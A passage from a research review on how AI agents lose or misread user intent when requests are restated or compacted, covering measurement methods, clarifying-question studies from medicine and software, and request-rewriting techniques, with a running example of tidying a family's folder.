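The two clinicians who worked on *OmitEHR* agreed on 180 of 250 possible omissions, with a kappa of 0.43. Both confirmed 71 of them (28%), and at least one confirmed 141 (56%), so the measured share of real omissions depends on whether one vote is enough. They agreed about as often on 250 possible omissions from a different system, but kappa was 0.18 because they rejected most of those and would have agreed on many of them by chance.

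Pairs of language models can agree more closely. The two model judges that Salle and colleagues used gave the same verdict on 239 of 269 instructions, with a kappa of 0.68. But models can share a mistake. In the tests by Fox and colleagues, a physician graded seven facts that two models had agreed were critical, and rated only three as critical and the other four one step lower. Weights set by models alone might therefore exaggerate the worst losses.

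Checks are more accurate when the model is asked narrow questions. When Gupta and colleagues asked a model one broad question about misplaced content, it found every fault they had planted but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes. Separate questions about each pair of sections distinguished faulty notes from sound ones much better, though the advantage shrank when the researchers put equal effort into wording both versions. This fits the results for checkers that list the facts first and then look for each one.

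Changes of force are harder to judge than omissions. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied what happens to doubt when language models reword scientific and medical sentences. A rater sees the original and the new version without knowing which is which, and rates on a five-point scale which one is more certain. When the rater is a model, it compares each pair in both orders, and contradictory results count as a tie.

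The 129 people who rated pairs this way agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's ratings matched the group's average better than a typical person's did. Several raters per item are therefore better than one, and a model may be a reasonable addition. Belem and colleagues used only statements of findings, so the method would need new tests on requests.

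They also counted increases and decreases in certainty separately, and most of the models they tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase it as to decrease it. The direction matters for plans too, because the folder plan makes a guess firmer and a requirement weaker, and an average of the two could show no change.

For requirements, raters should compare what each version lets the agent do, not just the verbs it uses. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that AI-written text uses "should" and "have to" less than human writing does, but "must" at least as often. A plan that turns "you have to ask me" into "the agent must ask" changes the style but not the rule. Raters could check for the four fields that Sun and colleagues used to describe a binding condition, such as who can give approval. Automatic similarity scores can't replace this comparison. *ImReq* (2026), which describes a tool for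 rewriting software requirements, warns that two texts can score as very similar even when one contains an extra "not" or a different number.

### How many requests would it take?

One plan can't give a useful rate for each kind of intent. In the folder example, most kinds have only one item, so their rates are all 0% or 100%.

In the coding sessions, the 36% loss rate for process instructions is based on only 39 instructions, so its 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true rates compatible with the result) runs from 23% to 52%. For the 96 feature requirements, the interval runs from 3% to 13%. Salle and colleagues therefore had enough data to show that process instructions were lost more often than feature requirements, but not to rank process instructions against scope exclusions.

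A researcher would need roughly 90 items of a given kind to estimate a loss rate of about 35% to within 10 percentage points. They would need about 330 items of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a difference between loss rates of 25% and 35%. The real numbers would be higher, because items from the same request tend to be kept or lost together. Rare kinds also require collecting many requests. If one request in ten expresses a doubt, it takes about 900 requests to collect 90 doubts.

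Inserting items into existing requests takes less work. Wang and colleagues got 750 tests by putting each of 15 instructions into each of 50 histories. But a result may reflect those particular sentences rather than the type of instruction. A researcher could use real requests for common kinds of intent and inserted items, worded in many ways, for rare ones.

### Separating loss from lack of ability

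An agent that moves Dad's letters while working from a plan might also have moved them if it had been given the user's own words. To test whether the plan caused the move, a researcher can give separate copies of the same agent four versions of the task.

| What the agent receives | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| The original request | What the agent can do with the user's own words |
| The plan alone | What happens after restating |
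| The plan with the lost item put back | Whether losing that item did the harm |
| The original request without the item | What the agent would have done anyway |

Wang and colleagues combine similar comparisons in a measure they call effective retention:

effective retention = (C − B) / (U − B)

C is how often the agent follows an instruction after compaction. B is how often it does the same thing when nobody has given the instruction, and U is how often it follows the instruction when the researchers add it back after compaction. For plans, C would be the result with the plan alone.

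Suppose an agent leaves the letters alone in 60% of runs when nobody mentions them (B), 95% when the plan includes the instruction (U), and 70% with the plan as written. Effective retention is (70 − 60) / (95 − 60), or about 29%. Most of the 70% comes from the agent's ordinary caution. The measure becomes unreliable when B is close to U, because a small change in behaviour then produces a large change in the score.

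Rewording can do harm even if nothing is lost. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%. As a control, they also gave the models all the pieces at once in a list. If a model does well with the list but badly in the conversation, the gradual delivery is the cause, not the rewording. A similar control for plans would be to restore every lost item. If the agent still did worse than with the original request, the format itself would be a likely cause.

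A control can also show that ability isn't the main problem. Liu and colleagues tested eight leading models, which succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the partial instruction than with the full specification of the same task. These gaps may not last, since *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the gap caused by revealing instructions gradually.

### Measuring the whole task at once

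In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) measured whether an assistant worked out the whole intended task before starting it. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of making decisions when part of the situation is hidden, in this case what the user wants.

A language model plays the user and starts with a vague request. In one example, the user wants a particular toy excavator but says only "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can ask questions for up to 15 turns, and the simulated user gradually becomes more specific. After each turn, the researchers ask the assistant to rank 15 candidate tasks by how likely each is to be the right one. The other 14 are similar products or altered versions of the task. The ranking happens in a separate thread, so the assistant can't use the candidates to decide what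 to ask. The assistant succeeds if it ranks the right task first when it decides to start work, which guessing would achieve 6.7% of the time.

| Setting | Typical model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, vague requests | 22.0% | 53.9% | Not tested |
| Professional work, vague requests | 27.6% | 40.0% | Not tested |
| Computing tasks, vague requests | 32.2% | 61.2% | Not tested |
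| Shopping, detailed requests, five products | About 25% | 36.9% | 48.0% |

The headline figures, 22% to 32% task recovery for models and 48% for people, therefore come from different tests. The human test used more detailed requests and only five products. On those products, the gap between people and the best model was 11 points, which could be due to chance with 50 human sessions. The gap between people and the typical model is more convincing. Results also varied greatly by product. People did worse than 13 of the 14 models at identifying the right dog treats, but better than all 14 at identifying the right travel mug.

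People's advantage over the models seems to come from how they asked questions. The models' median success rose from about 25% to 49.5% when they ranked the candidates using conversations that people had conducted, so they could interpret the answers but hadn't obtained such answers with their own questions.

GPT-5.4 started work after one or two turns on average in all three settings, when its uncertainty about the task had hardly fallen. Gemini and Claude models took about four to six turns. Each model took about the same number of turns whatever the task. Even after six to nine turns, Qwen3.5-9B found the right product only 15.8% of the time. The researchers ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and newer models may behave differently.

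This score shows whether the assistant found the task, but not which kind of intent it missed. Most of the wrong candidates differ from the real request in what to produce, such as the brand of a product or the accuracy a program has to reach. A researcher could adapt the method by writing 14 variants of the folder request, each with one item changed, and asking an agent that has seen only the plan to pick out the original. With this plan, the agent could not tell the original from a variant that doesn't mention Dad's letters.

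### Simulated users

Dai, He and colleagues checked their simulated user against real people. Assistants found the right product in 40.9% of conversations with people and 42.0% with the simulation. But the people were describing something they had already bought, so the check covers only detailed requests, not the vague ones that produced the 22% to 32% results. Scores also depend on the simulation's design, since all three assistants tested scored higher when the researchers stopped the simulated user's intent from developing during the conversation.

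Other studies give more reason for caution about simulated users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out customer-service tasks that researchers normally give to simulated users. The 31 simulators they tested were more cooperative than people, gave more of the information at the start, and objected less when the agent made a mistake. A study that relied on such simulators would underestimate how much real people leave unsaid. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user, which is almost as large as the difference between 22% and 32%.

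Testing the simulators may not solve the problem. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) examined four sets of such tests. None detected a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback than the others, even though the bias changed the agents' scores and rankings.

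## Which questions recover what people leave out?

An agent can use *elicitation* to find out which papers the family's solicitor needs. Elicitation means asking in ways that bring out what a person wants but has not said. Medical researchers have tested this on people, in one case by changing one word in a doctor's question.

### One word in a doctor's question

Patients often bring several concerns to a visit and discuss only some of them. Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, tested whether a follow-up question would help. They recruited 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a Pennsylvania town, and 224 patients with acute conditions. Before the visit, each patient listed the concerns they wanted to discuss. Each doctor saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned the doctor to ask later patients one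 of two questions, once the patient had explained their main concern:

- "Is there **anything** else you want to address in the visit today?"
- "Is there **something** else you want to address in the visit today?"

Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 53% said yes when the doctor asked about "anything else" and 90% said yes when the doctor asked about "something else", according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor can dramatically reduce*, a summary by AHRQ, the US government's health research agency. In ordinary visits, 37% of patients with several concerns left with at least one nontrivial concern unaddressed. Compared with those visits, asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns. The result for "anything else" was not clearly different from ordinary visits, though it may have had a smaller benefit that the trial couldn't detect. Neither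 question made visits longer.

The proposed explanation is that "any" suggests the answer will be no. English speakers say "I don't have any pain" but "I have some pain", so a patient may hear "anything else?" as a sign that the doctor hopes to finish.

Neither question increased the number of concerns that patients raised but had not listed beforehand. The better wording helped people say what they already meant to, but it didn't make them think of anything new. If an agent asked the user with the family folder whether there was something else, the user might remember to mention Dad's letters, but would be less likely to bring up a list of the solicitor's papers if they had never thought of one.

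A British trial did not find the same effect. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues assigned 21 general practitioners to ask about "some other concerns", ask about "any other concerns" or carry on as usual. The wording made no apparent difference to how many concerns the 320 patients discussed. But only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers said they had left without raising everything they had planned to, so there was little to recover. Even without the new questions, about half of patients raised further concerns unprompted.

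The British wording may also have weakened the effect, because "Are there some other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?" is less natural English than "Is there something else?" The study was a feasibility trial and reported no significance tests, so it doesn't refute the American result. But it suggests that the size of the benefit depends on how much patients would otherwise leave unsaid.

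Another option is to ask a question that assumes there is more to say. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2024) reports that researchers there recommend "what else?" over "anything else?", because patients are more likely to raise concerns in response to direct questions. The same researchers suggest opening with "Is there anything in particular you want to discuss today?", so they evidently don't object to every question that uses "anything".

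### Asking early

In medicine, agenda-setting means that the doctor and patient agree near the start of a visit on what to cover. *Agenda-setting revisited* (Robinson, Tate and Heritage, 2016) examined recordings of 407 American visits to see how often doctors asked about further concerns without prompting from researchers. Doctors asked in 131 visits (32%), but in only three of those visits immediately after the patient had explained the main concern. Of the 85 doctors, 34 never asked.

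| What the doctor asked about | When | Times asked | Patient raised something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other concerns | Before the end of history-taking | 22 | 11 (50%) |
| Other concerns | Later | 51 | 12 (24%) |
| Other questions | Almost always later | 58 | 4 (7%) |

Asking patients "Do you have any questions?" never produced a new medical concern. In the four cases where they responded with something, they said more about the problem they had already described. Agents could make the same mistake by ending a plan with "Any questions?", which invites the user to ask about the plan rather than add to the request.

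Asking early may have worked better partly because some patients had presumably raised their other concerns by the end of the visit, leaving fewer to mention. But late questions also tend to come at bad moments. *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, a review of research on recorded conversations, describes doctors asking about final concerns while typing, without looking at the patient, or while standing up to end the visit.

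It is less clear whether agenda-setting improves patients' health. *Agenda-setting in the clinical encounter* notes that earlier studies associate it with greater satisfaction and fewer unaddressed concerns, but that researchers have defined and measured it inconsistently. *Agenda setting and visit openings in primary care visits* reports that estimates of how often it happens range from 32% to 68% of visits, probably in part because the studies counted different things. It also reports that agenda-setting had no significant effect on visit length, which matters because lack of time is an obvious reason not to ask.

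A form can put the question to patients before the visit, when they have time to think. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* describes an online form that patients received as a link in a text message. Only 15% of patients filled it in at the first practice, but after revisions 50% did at the third. The form worked best for people who were comfortable with technology and had worries they might otherwise have kept to themselves. Those patients felt their doctor was better prepared. A form for an agent might have the same weakness, because people who find it hard to describe a task may also be the least willing to fill in a form about it.

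### What people know but don't think to say

Software developers have a similar problem in requirements interviews, where an analyst asks the future users of a program what it needs to do. People readily describe a fault that annoys them every day, but they are less likely to mention what analysts call tacit knowledge, the things they do without thinking or assume everyone knows.

Asking whether there is something else does little to uncover tacit knowledge, because the person doesn't realise there is anything to mention. Analysts therefore may also watch someone do the job, or ask about a particular occasion, such as the last time it went wrong. An agent could ask the user with the family folder, "What did the solicitor ask for last time?" The user might find the answer in an old email, even if they had never thought of it as a requirement.

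Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined experts' comments on 112 bug reports that lacked important details. Many of the reports did not include the error message or another description of the specific failure, although people reporting a bug have often just seen this information on the screen. They may not know that a developer could use it to find the faulty code.

### How often agents ask, and when an answer helps

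Agents differ greatly in how readily they ask questions. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models simulated office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user about it. Across 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions with questions, the first one came on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

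Models that asked more often did not get better results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. The models differ in many other ways, so the gap in success rates doesn't show that Claude asked better questions.

To find out when an answer is most useful, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which agents couldn't ask anything. Instead, the user sent the missing information at a set point, chosen relative to how long the agent usually took with complete instructions. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. An "input" here is a source of data the agent needs.

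| Missing information | Never missing | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tasks using software tools | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, short tasks using software tools | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, coding tasks | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, coding tasks | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, coding tasks | 81% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

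In the short tasks, learning the goal helped a lot at the start but hardly at all from the halfway point on. An agent that has spent half its steps making the wrong thing has little time left to make the right one. In the coding tasks, even very late information was better than none, which contradicts the paper's general claim that an answer after the midpoint does more harm than never asking. A few results are consistent with that claim. In the short tasks, agents that received a missing input at the 90% point did worse than agents that never received it, but this result comes from only 28 combinations of task and model. The other differences in that direction were small or came from even fewer combinations.

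The coding results probably understate the harm caused by delay. Some of those tasks normally took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same time. The measure also covers only whether the agent eventually succeeded. An agent that learns about Dad's letters at the 90% point may still produce a tidy folder, but it may already have deleted a letter.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that the models ask too late, especially about goals. That is plausible, but their evidence combines different kinds of task. They recorded the models' own questions in the office tasks, where agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions, so supplying a missing goal made almost no difference, whether early or late.

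### What agents ask about

An agent can ask at the right time but about the wrong thing. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested nine models on 74 web tasks, such as booking travel and hiring a freelancer. A language model played 44 invented users, including experts, older people and people in a hurry. It restated each task in the user's own words, sometimes leaving out details or adding conditions, and answered up to five questions from the agent. The agent never saw the original instruction.

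The agents met 69% of the requirements when they received the original instruction and 44% when they received a user's version. They asked 609 questions in all:

- 24% concerned a requirement that the user had left out.
- 53% concerned one that the user had already stated.
- 23% concerned none of the task's requirements.

Some questions about stated requirements were useful. When a user had asked to review something before the agent acted, agents asked a question in 78% of runs on tasks such as booking or sending, mostly to get confirmation. For example, "Shall I delete these?" would be a question about something already stated, but the user with the family folder had asked for that check.

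The newer models in this test still varied widely in how often they asked questions. When the task was to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while the other seven models asked in fewer than 5%. Yet users omitted details most often in these tasks. Agents asked more often before taking an action, perhaps because a wrong booking is a more obvious mistake than an incomplete answer.

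Asking about an omitted requirement didn't guarantee that an agent would meet it. In the information tasks, agents that asked met the requirement in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), while agents given the original instruction met the same requirements 61% of the time. In the action tasks, agents that asked met the requirement in 14 of 20 cases (70%).

The simulated user's answer conflicted with the task in 9% of cases. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other runs in which the agent asked a question. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent that received the original instruction didn't ask and succeeded.

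Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before doing anything. Its score on the users' versions fell from 43.4% to 42.1%, which could be due to chance. On the 36 action tasks with the original, already complete instructions, its score fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five of these tasks went from success to failure because the simulated user answered with a condition that was not in the task and the model followed it.

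This is weak evidence against asking real people. A real user knows which year they mean and usually wants any condition they add. The scoring treats the original instruction as correct, so an agent that obeyed a new condition could lose points for doing what the user said. But real users also misremember dates and invent preferences when pressed for an answer, so the risk exists outside simulations too.

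Better questions would not have prevented most of the losses either. In 59.9% of the runs that scored lower than the original instruction, the agent made a mistake while acting on what the user had asked for. Only 17.1% lost points solely because the user never mentioned a requirement. This share was 22.9% for the simulated older users and 6.2% for the simulated experts. A language model simulated both groups, so these figures don't measure how much real older users leave out.

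### Questions that users can answer

A question about missing information is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. To study this, Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite 500 real bug reports to leave out some of the information. GPT-5 and a smaller version, GPT-5 nano, then wrote questions about each shortened report. The researchers called a question answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not.

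They compared the answerable questions with the unanswerable ones and found four modest differences.

| Answerable questions tended to | Example | Unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for something the user can share | Share the error trace | What order do the internal components run in? |
| Ask for a precise value | Which version of Python? | What is the best version? |
| Ask for a small amount | A ten-line script that shows the fault | Describe your whole system |
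| Ask about something the user can do or see | Run this test and send the output | What would happen if you rewrote it? |

The same distinction applies to the family's folder. If the agent asks, "Can you forward the solicitor's last email?", the user can find it in a minute. Answering "What filing structure would best support the legal process?" would require the user to do the agent's job.

The definition of "answerable" is only a rough guide to what people know. Someone who reported a bug could easily look up their Python version even if the full report didn't mention it, and they might no longer have an error message that the report included.

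Asking more questions did not reliably help agents fix more bugs. As the number of questions grew, a smaller share were answerable, and the rate at which agents fixed the bugs levelled off. Each extra question also takes up the user's time, and irrelevant answers give the agent more text to sort through. The comparison was between question sets of different lengths, so harder bugs may have prompted longer sets, which would explain part of the pattern.

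### Choosing the most useful question

An agent can compare questions mathematically before asking them. It lists what the user might mean, estimates how likely each possibility is, and calculates how much each question would reduce its uncertainty on average. This average reduction is called the question's *expected information gain*.

Suppose the agent thinks the solicitor's papers could be for a house sale, a claim on the home insurance, a will or a tax bill, and considers all four equally likely. Uncertainty is measured in bits:

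uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p

p is the probability of each possibility, and Σ means adding up the results for all possibilities. Four equally likely possibilities give 2 bits of uncertainty. "Is it about the house?" would leave two possibilities whatever the answer, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so its expected gain is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Asking "What are the papers for?" would gain all 2 bits if the user knows the answer. If there is only a 40% chance that the user knows, and the agent learns nothing from "I don't know", the expected gain falls to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 bits. The narrower question is then more informative, provided the user can answer it.

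But information gain doesn't measure how much a mistake would matter. Suppose arranging the files for the wrong purpose would cause the user 4 points of trouble, while disturbing something they wanted left alone would cause 100. The agent assigns a 5% chance to the folder containing something else it should leave alone. The table also shows the average trouble each question would avoid.

| Question | Expected information gain | Trouble avoided on average |
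|---|---|---|
| Is it about the house? | 1 bit | 1 point |
| What are the papers for? (user certainly knows) | 2 bits | 3 points |
| What are the papers for? (40% chance that user knows) | 0.8 bits | 1.2 points |
| Is there something else I should leave alone? | 0.29 bits | 5 points |

In the first row, an agent that guesses the purpose without asking is wrong 75% of the time and loses 3 points on average. After hearing the answer, it is wrong half the time and loses 2 points on average. In the last row, asking avoids a 5% chance of losing 100 points.

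The question about limits gains the least information but avoids the most trouble, so an agent that chose questions only by information gain would ask it last, if at all. An agent should also subtract the trouble that asking causes the user from the trouble the question avoids. If every question caused 2 points of trouble, the only ones worth asking would be the one about limits and, if the user is certain to know the answer, the one about purpose.

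Gulati and colleagues cite two approaches to clarifying questions that researchers have used with language models. Rao and Daumé (2018) ranked questions by the expected value of a perfect answer, and Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) treat clarification like designing an experiment.

The calculation is only as good as the list of possibilities. If the papers are for a dispute with a neighbour and the agent never considered that, the house question may leave it confident in the wrong answer. An open question is safer here because the user can give an answer the agent didn't expect. The agent also has to act on its uncertainty. In tests by Dai, He and colleagues, some models started work while still very unsure of the task.

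### Training a model to ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions for a separate coding agent. They first showed it 3,000 examples of shortened bug reports with suitable questions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training favours those with higher scores. Another language model scored each set of questions on four points:

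1. The report doesn't already contain the answers.
2. The questions are specific to this report and don't repeat each other.
3. The user could answer them.
4. They ask about the kinds of information that most affect whether an agent succeeds.

A question set that scored too low on one criterion earned no points for later criteria. Otherwise, the model could have scored well on answerability by asking about things already in the report.

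The researchers estimated the weights for the fourth point from 700 test runs. Error information appeared to be the most useful and descriptions of the expected behaviour less useful, but the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

They then tested the questions on 250 shortened reports, with a simulated user that answered from the full report.

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
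|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI fixed about as many bugs as GPT-5, a difference of three reports, while asking 41% fewer questions. The two differed more in what they asked about, with 26.4% of CLARITI's questions concerning the error, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. For one report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, while CLARITI asked no questions.

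When CLARITI was trained without the answerability score, its result fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. The researchers take this as evidence that unanswerable questions do harm. Their own figures make that doubtful, because the share of answerable questions fell only from about 37% to 34%, and GPT-5 nano fixed 29.6% of the bugs with the same 34%. Something else about the questions must have changed as well.

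This shows that a model can learn to ask fewer and better questions about bug reports, but the same training may not help with a family's folder, where there is no test to run at the end and the most important missing detail may be a wish rather than a fact. The simulated user also answered every question it could, while a real person might give up after two.

### Ask, look or go ahead?

Agents don't have to ask about everything they don't know. In the coding sessions that Liu and colleagues examined, agents could have looked at the project and inferred about half of the useful requirements that users added later. Asking about those would have wasted the user's time. Similarly, an agent that opens the family folder may find a letter from the solicitor listing the papers, so it doesn't need to ask which ones they are.

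Limits are different because they often leave no trace. Nothing in the folder would show that Dad's letters matter more than old gas bills. Tests by Huang and colleagues also showed that agents rarely ask about missing constraints. So there is a good case for having the agent ask about limits whenever it is about to delete, send or pay for something, even if the request seems complete.

The main objections to asking are burden and delay. People hand work to agents so that they can do something else. If the agent stops to ask a question an hour after the user has gone out, the job may stall all afternoon. A question at the start is much less disruptive because the user is still there, but the agent has less information then and may ask about something it would soon have found for itself. Looking quickly through the folder first would avoid some of these questions. Putting the rest into one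 short message would also suit a user who dreads opening the folder.

Some questions are about preferences the user has not formed yet. A user who has to choose between "by date" and "by topic" before seeing the folders may pick one just to end the conversation. It can be better for the agent to act first on a small scale, for example by copying twenty files into a sample arrangement and asking what is wrong with it. Reacting to a concrete example is usually easier than describing a preference without one.

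Acting first is reasonable only if the user can undo the result. Copying twenty files does no harm, but deleting twenty duplicates might. A sample can also lead the user to accept a mediocre arrangement because it is already there. Asking the user to confirm a full plan has the same problem.

### Would a doctor's question work for an agent?

These agent studies can't show whether users would tell an agent more if it asked "Is there something else I should know before I start?" instead of "Anything else?" because none of them tested a question format from medicine. Gulati and colleagues varied when the missing information arrived, Li and colleagues required the agent to ask a question but let it choose which one, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a model on what to ask about.

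The effect may be smaller with AI agents than Heritage and colleagues found with doctors. A patient has to answer on the spot, in front of a doctor who may seem busy. Someone typing to an agent can pause, reread their request and add to it, and has less reason to worry about taking up the agent's time. But a user in a hurry may be just as ready to type "no".

The medical trial would be fairly easy to adapt. Researchers could have people privately list everything they want from a task before sending a request, then randomly assign the agent to ask about "something else", ask about "anything else", ask for a specific example or start work without asking. They could compare the conversation with the private list to see which question recovered the most of what people already had in mind, and interview people afterwards to look for requirements that weren't on the list.

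The participants would have to be real people, because a language model playing a user is given the whole task and may not respond to "anything else?" as a cue to say no.

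## Does rewriting a request or reading it back protect intent?

Restating a request can lose parts of it, but the whole conversation can include instructions the user has since dropped. Suppose the user with the family folder asks for subfolders by year and agrees to archive everything from before 2015. Later they decide on subfolders by person instead and drop the archive idea. An agent that reads the whole conversation finds both filing schemes and the old archive rule, while a good restatement would include only the subfolders by person.

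### When the user changes their mind

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) spread tasks with known answers, such as school maths problems and database queries, over several messages. A scripted user added details, corrected them, or switched from one task to a related one. With six such changes, GPT 5.5's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. It fell by 2 points with two corrections alone and by 11.5 with two switches.

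The researchers then restated everything the user currently wanted at each turn. On database queries with task switches, this raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the user gave the whole task at once. They wrote the restatements from the known task, so nothing was missing. An agent that had to write its own restatements would probably gain less.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced IntentFlux, a test that focuses on requests the user later changes or withdraws. The simulated user may ask for one programming language and then switch to another, or set a condition and later drop it. Eight models got 58% to 64% of the tasks fully right when given the final request directly, but only 18% to 26% in the hardest conversations.

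Conversation length alone doesn't explain the drop. In one comparison, the model averaged 0.469 out of 1 when the user changed their mind along the way. Over the same number of turns, it averaged 0.734, close to its 0.778 for a single message, when the user stated everything at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed.

The same researchers built StateForge to deal with this. After each message from the user, a second model updates a list of the requirements still in force. If the user withdraws something, that model also removes any conclusions that depended on it. The agent sees the list as well as the conversation. The next table gives average scores on 125 tasks.

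| What the agent worked from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation, with a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| The conversation, with compaction | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a correct list | 0.549 |
| The final request alone, in one message | 0.778 |

Ordinary summaries barely helped, perhaps because a summary can keep both the old request and the new one. StateForge's list closed about a quarter of the gap between the conversation and the single message. Even a perfect list closed less than half of it, so old requests seem to do harm as long as the agent can still see them.

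The gain may not come from the list itself. When Zhang and colleagues reran the test and gave plain recaps the same amount of computation, the recaps scored 0.403 and 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, differences that could be due to chance. The quality of the restatement mattered more. When a very small model kept the list, the score fell to 0.156, well below the agent's score without a list in the first run.

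Nobody itemised what StateForge's lists left out. The higher score with a correct list shows that its lists contained mistakes, but not whether those mistakes were omissions, additions or wishes the user had withdrawn.

Users can also restate the request themselves. In a separate test with simulated deliveries and bookings, the agent's average score was 0.594 when the user's changes were scattered through the conversation and 0.720 when the user repeated the complete final request at the end. The agent completed 19% of tasks perfectly in both cases.

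### Rewriting the conversation before planning

StateForge adds a list to the conversation. Other systems replace the conversation with a rewritten request, so whatever the rewrite drops is gone.

Mitra, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RECAP* with 810 conversations written by language models and checked by people. In some, the user changes their mind, wanders off the subject or wants several things at once. For the main comparison, the researchers used part of this collection and gave a planning model one of three texts: the whole conversation, an ordinary summary, or a single sentence stating what the user now wanted. Three people then compared the resulting plans in pairs.

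| What the planner received | Its plan won | Tie | Its plan lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 16.7% | 56.2% | 27.1% |
| Ordinary summary | 13.8% | 59.5% | 26.7% |
| One sentence on the latest intent | 31.9% | 59.5% | 8.6% |

The single sentence helped most when the user had changed their mind. In those conversations, plans based on it won 50% of comparisons and lost 5%, while plans based on the ordinary summary won 2% and lost 50%. When the request was clear from the start, all three versions did about equally well. *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI Planning*, Megagon Labs' account of its own work, reports that rewriting consistently beat the raw conversation. The table supports that for the single sentence but not for the summary.

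In a second study, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a "mediator" between the user and the assistant. They used the tests by Laban and colleagues in which a user reveals a complete instruction piece by piece. The mediator is a language model that rewrites the conversation so far as one full request, as if the user had written it. It follows rules that another model worked out by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions.

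| What the assistant received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.9% | 92.7% |
| Conversation in pieces | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| Conversation with an ordinary summary | 54.7% | Not reported |
| Conversation with a memory system | 56.5% | Not reported |
| Mediator's rewrite | 73.9% | 72.6% |

The mediator recovered more than half of the loss, but some of that may be because its rules came from the same four kinds of task used in the test. For instance, one rule was to end with the main question, as maths problems usually do, though people asking for help with a folder usually don't.

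### Leaving out what the agent said

A rewrite can also preserve the agent's misunderstandings. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes AC3, a method that rebuilds the request from the user's messages alone. A model then compares the agent's earlier work with that request and keeps a note of what was right.

On 107 database tasks, accuracy was 56.1% with the full conversation and 75.7% with one version of AC3. A faithful summary will usually repeat any mistake in the conversation, and instructing a model to write one gave accuracy of 47.7% to 53.3%, no better than the full conversation.

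Rewriting the request helped only when the model doing it couldn't see the agent's messages. On a set of difficult maths problems, another version of AC3 scored 80% with those messages hidden and 40% with them visible, compared with 60% without rewriting. These are single runs on a small set, but the same thing happened with code.

This approach suits requests that the user's own messages fully describe. It doesn't suit a request like "use the second arrangement you suggested", because the arrangement is in the agent's message. In simulated customer-service calls, where the agent had to remember the results of its own checks, every version of AC3 scored below the full conversation, although the difference for the mildest version could be due to chance.

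### What the rewrites dropped

Neither the RECAP study (Mitra and colleagues) nor the mediator study (Liu and colleagues) counted what its rewrites left out. RECAP's judges compared finished plans, and the mediator study checked final answers, so an omission affected the results only if it made a plan look worse or an answer wrong.

Published examples show how much a rewrite can miss. In one RECAP conversation, a user wants to bake a birthday cake, then decides on chocolate chip cookies instead. The researchers' example of a good rewrite is "Prepare a batch of fresh chocolate chip cookies." It omits the birthday, which may determine how many cookies the user needs and when. Another user wants to learn two programming languages and, when asked why, mentions building apps. The example of a bad rewrite, "Build mobile and web apps", includes the user's purpose but omits learning the languages.

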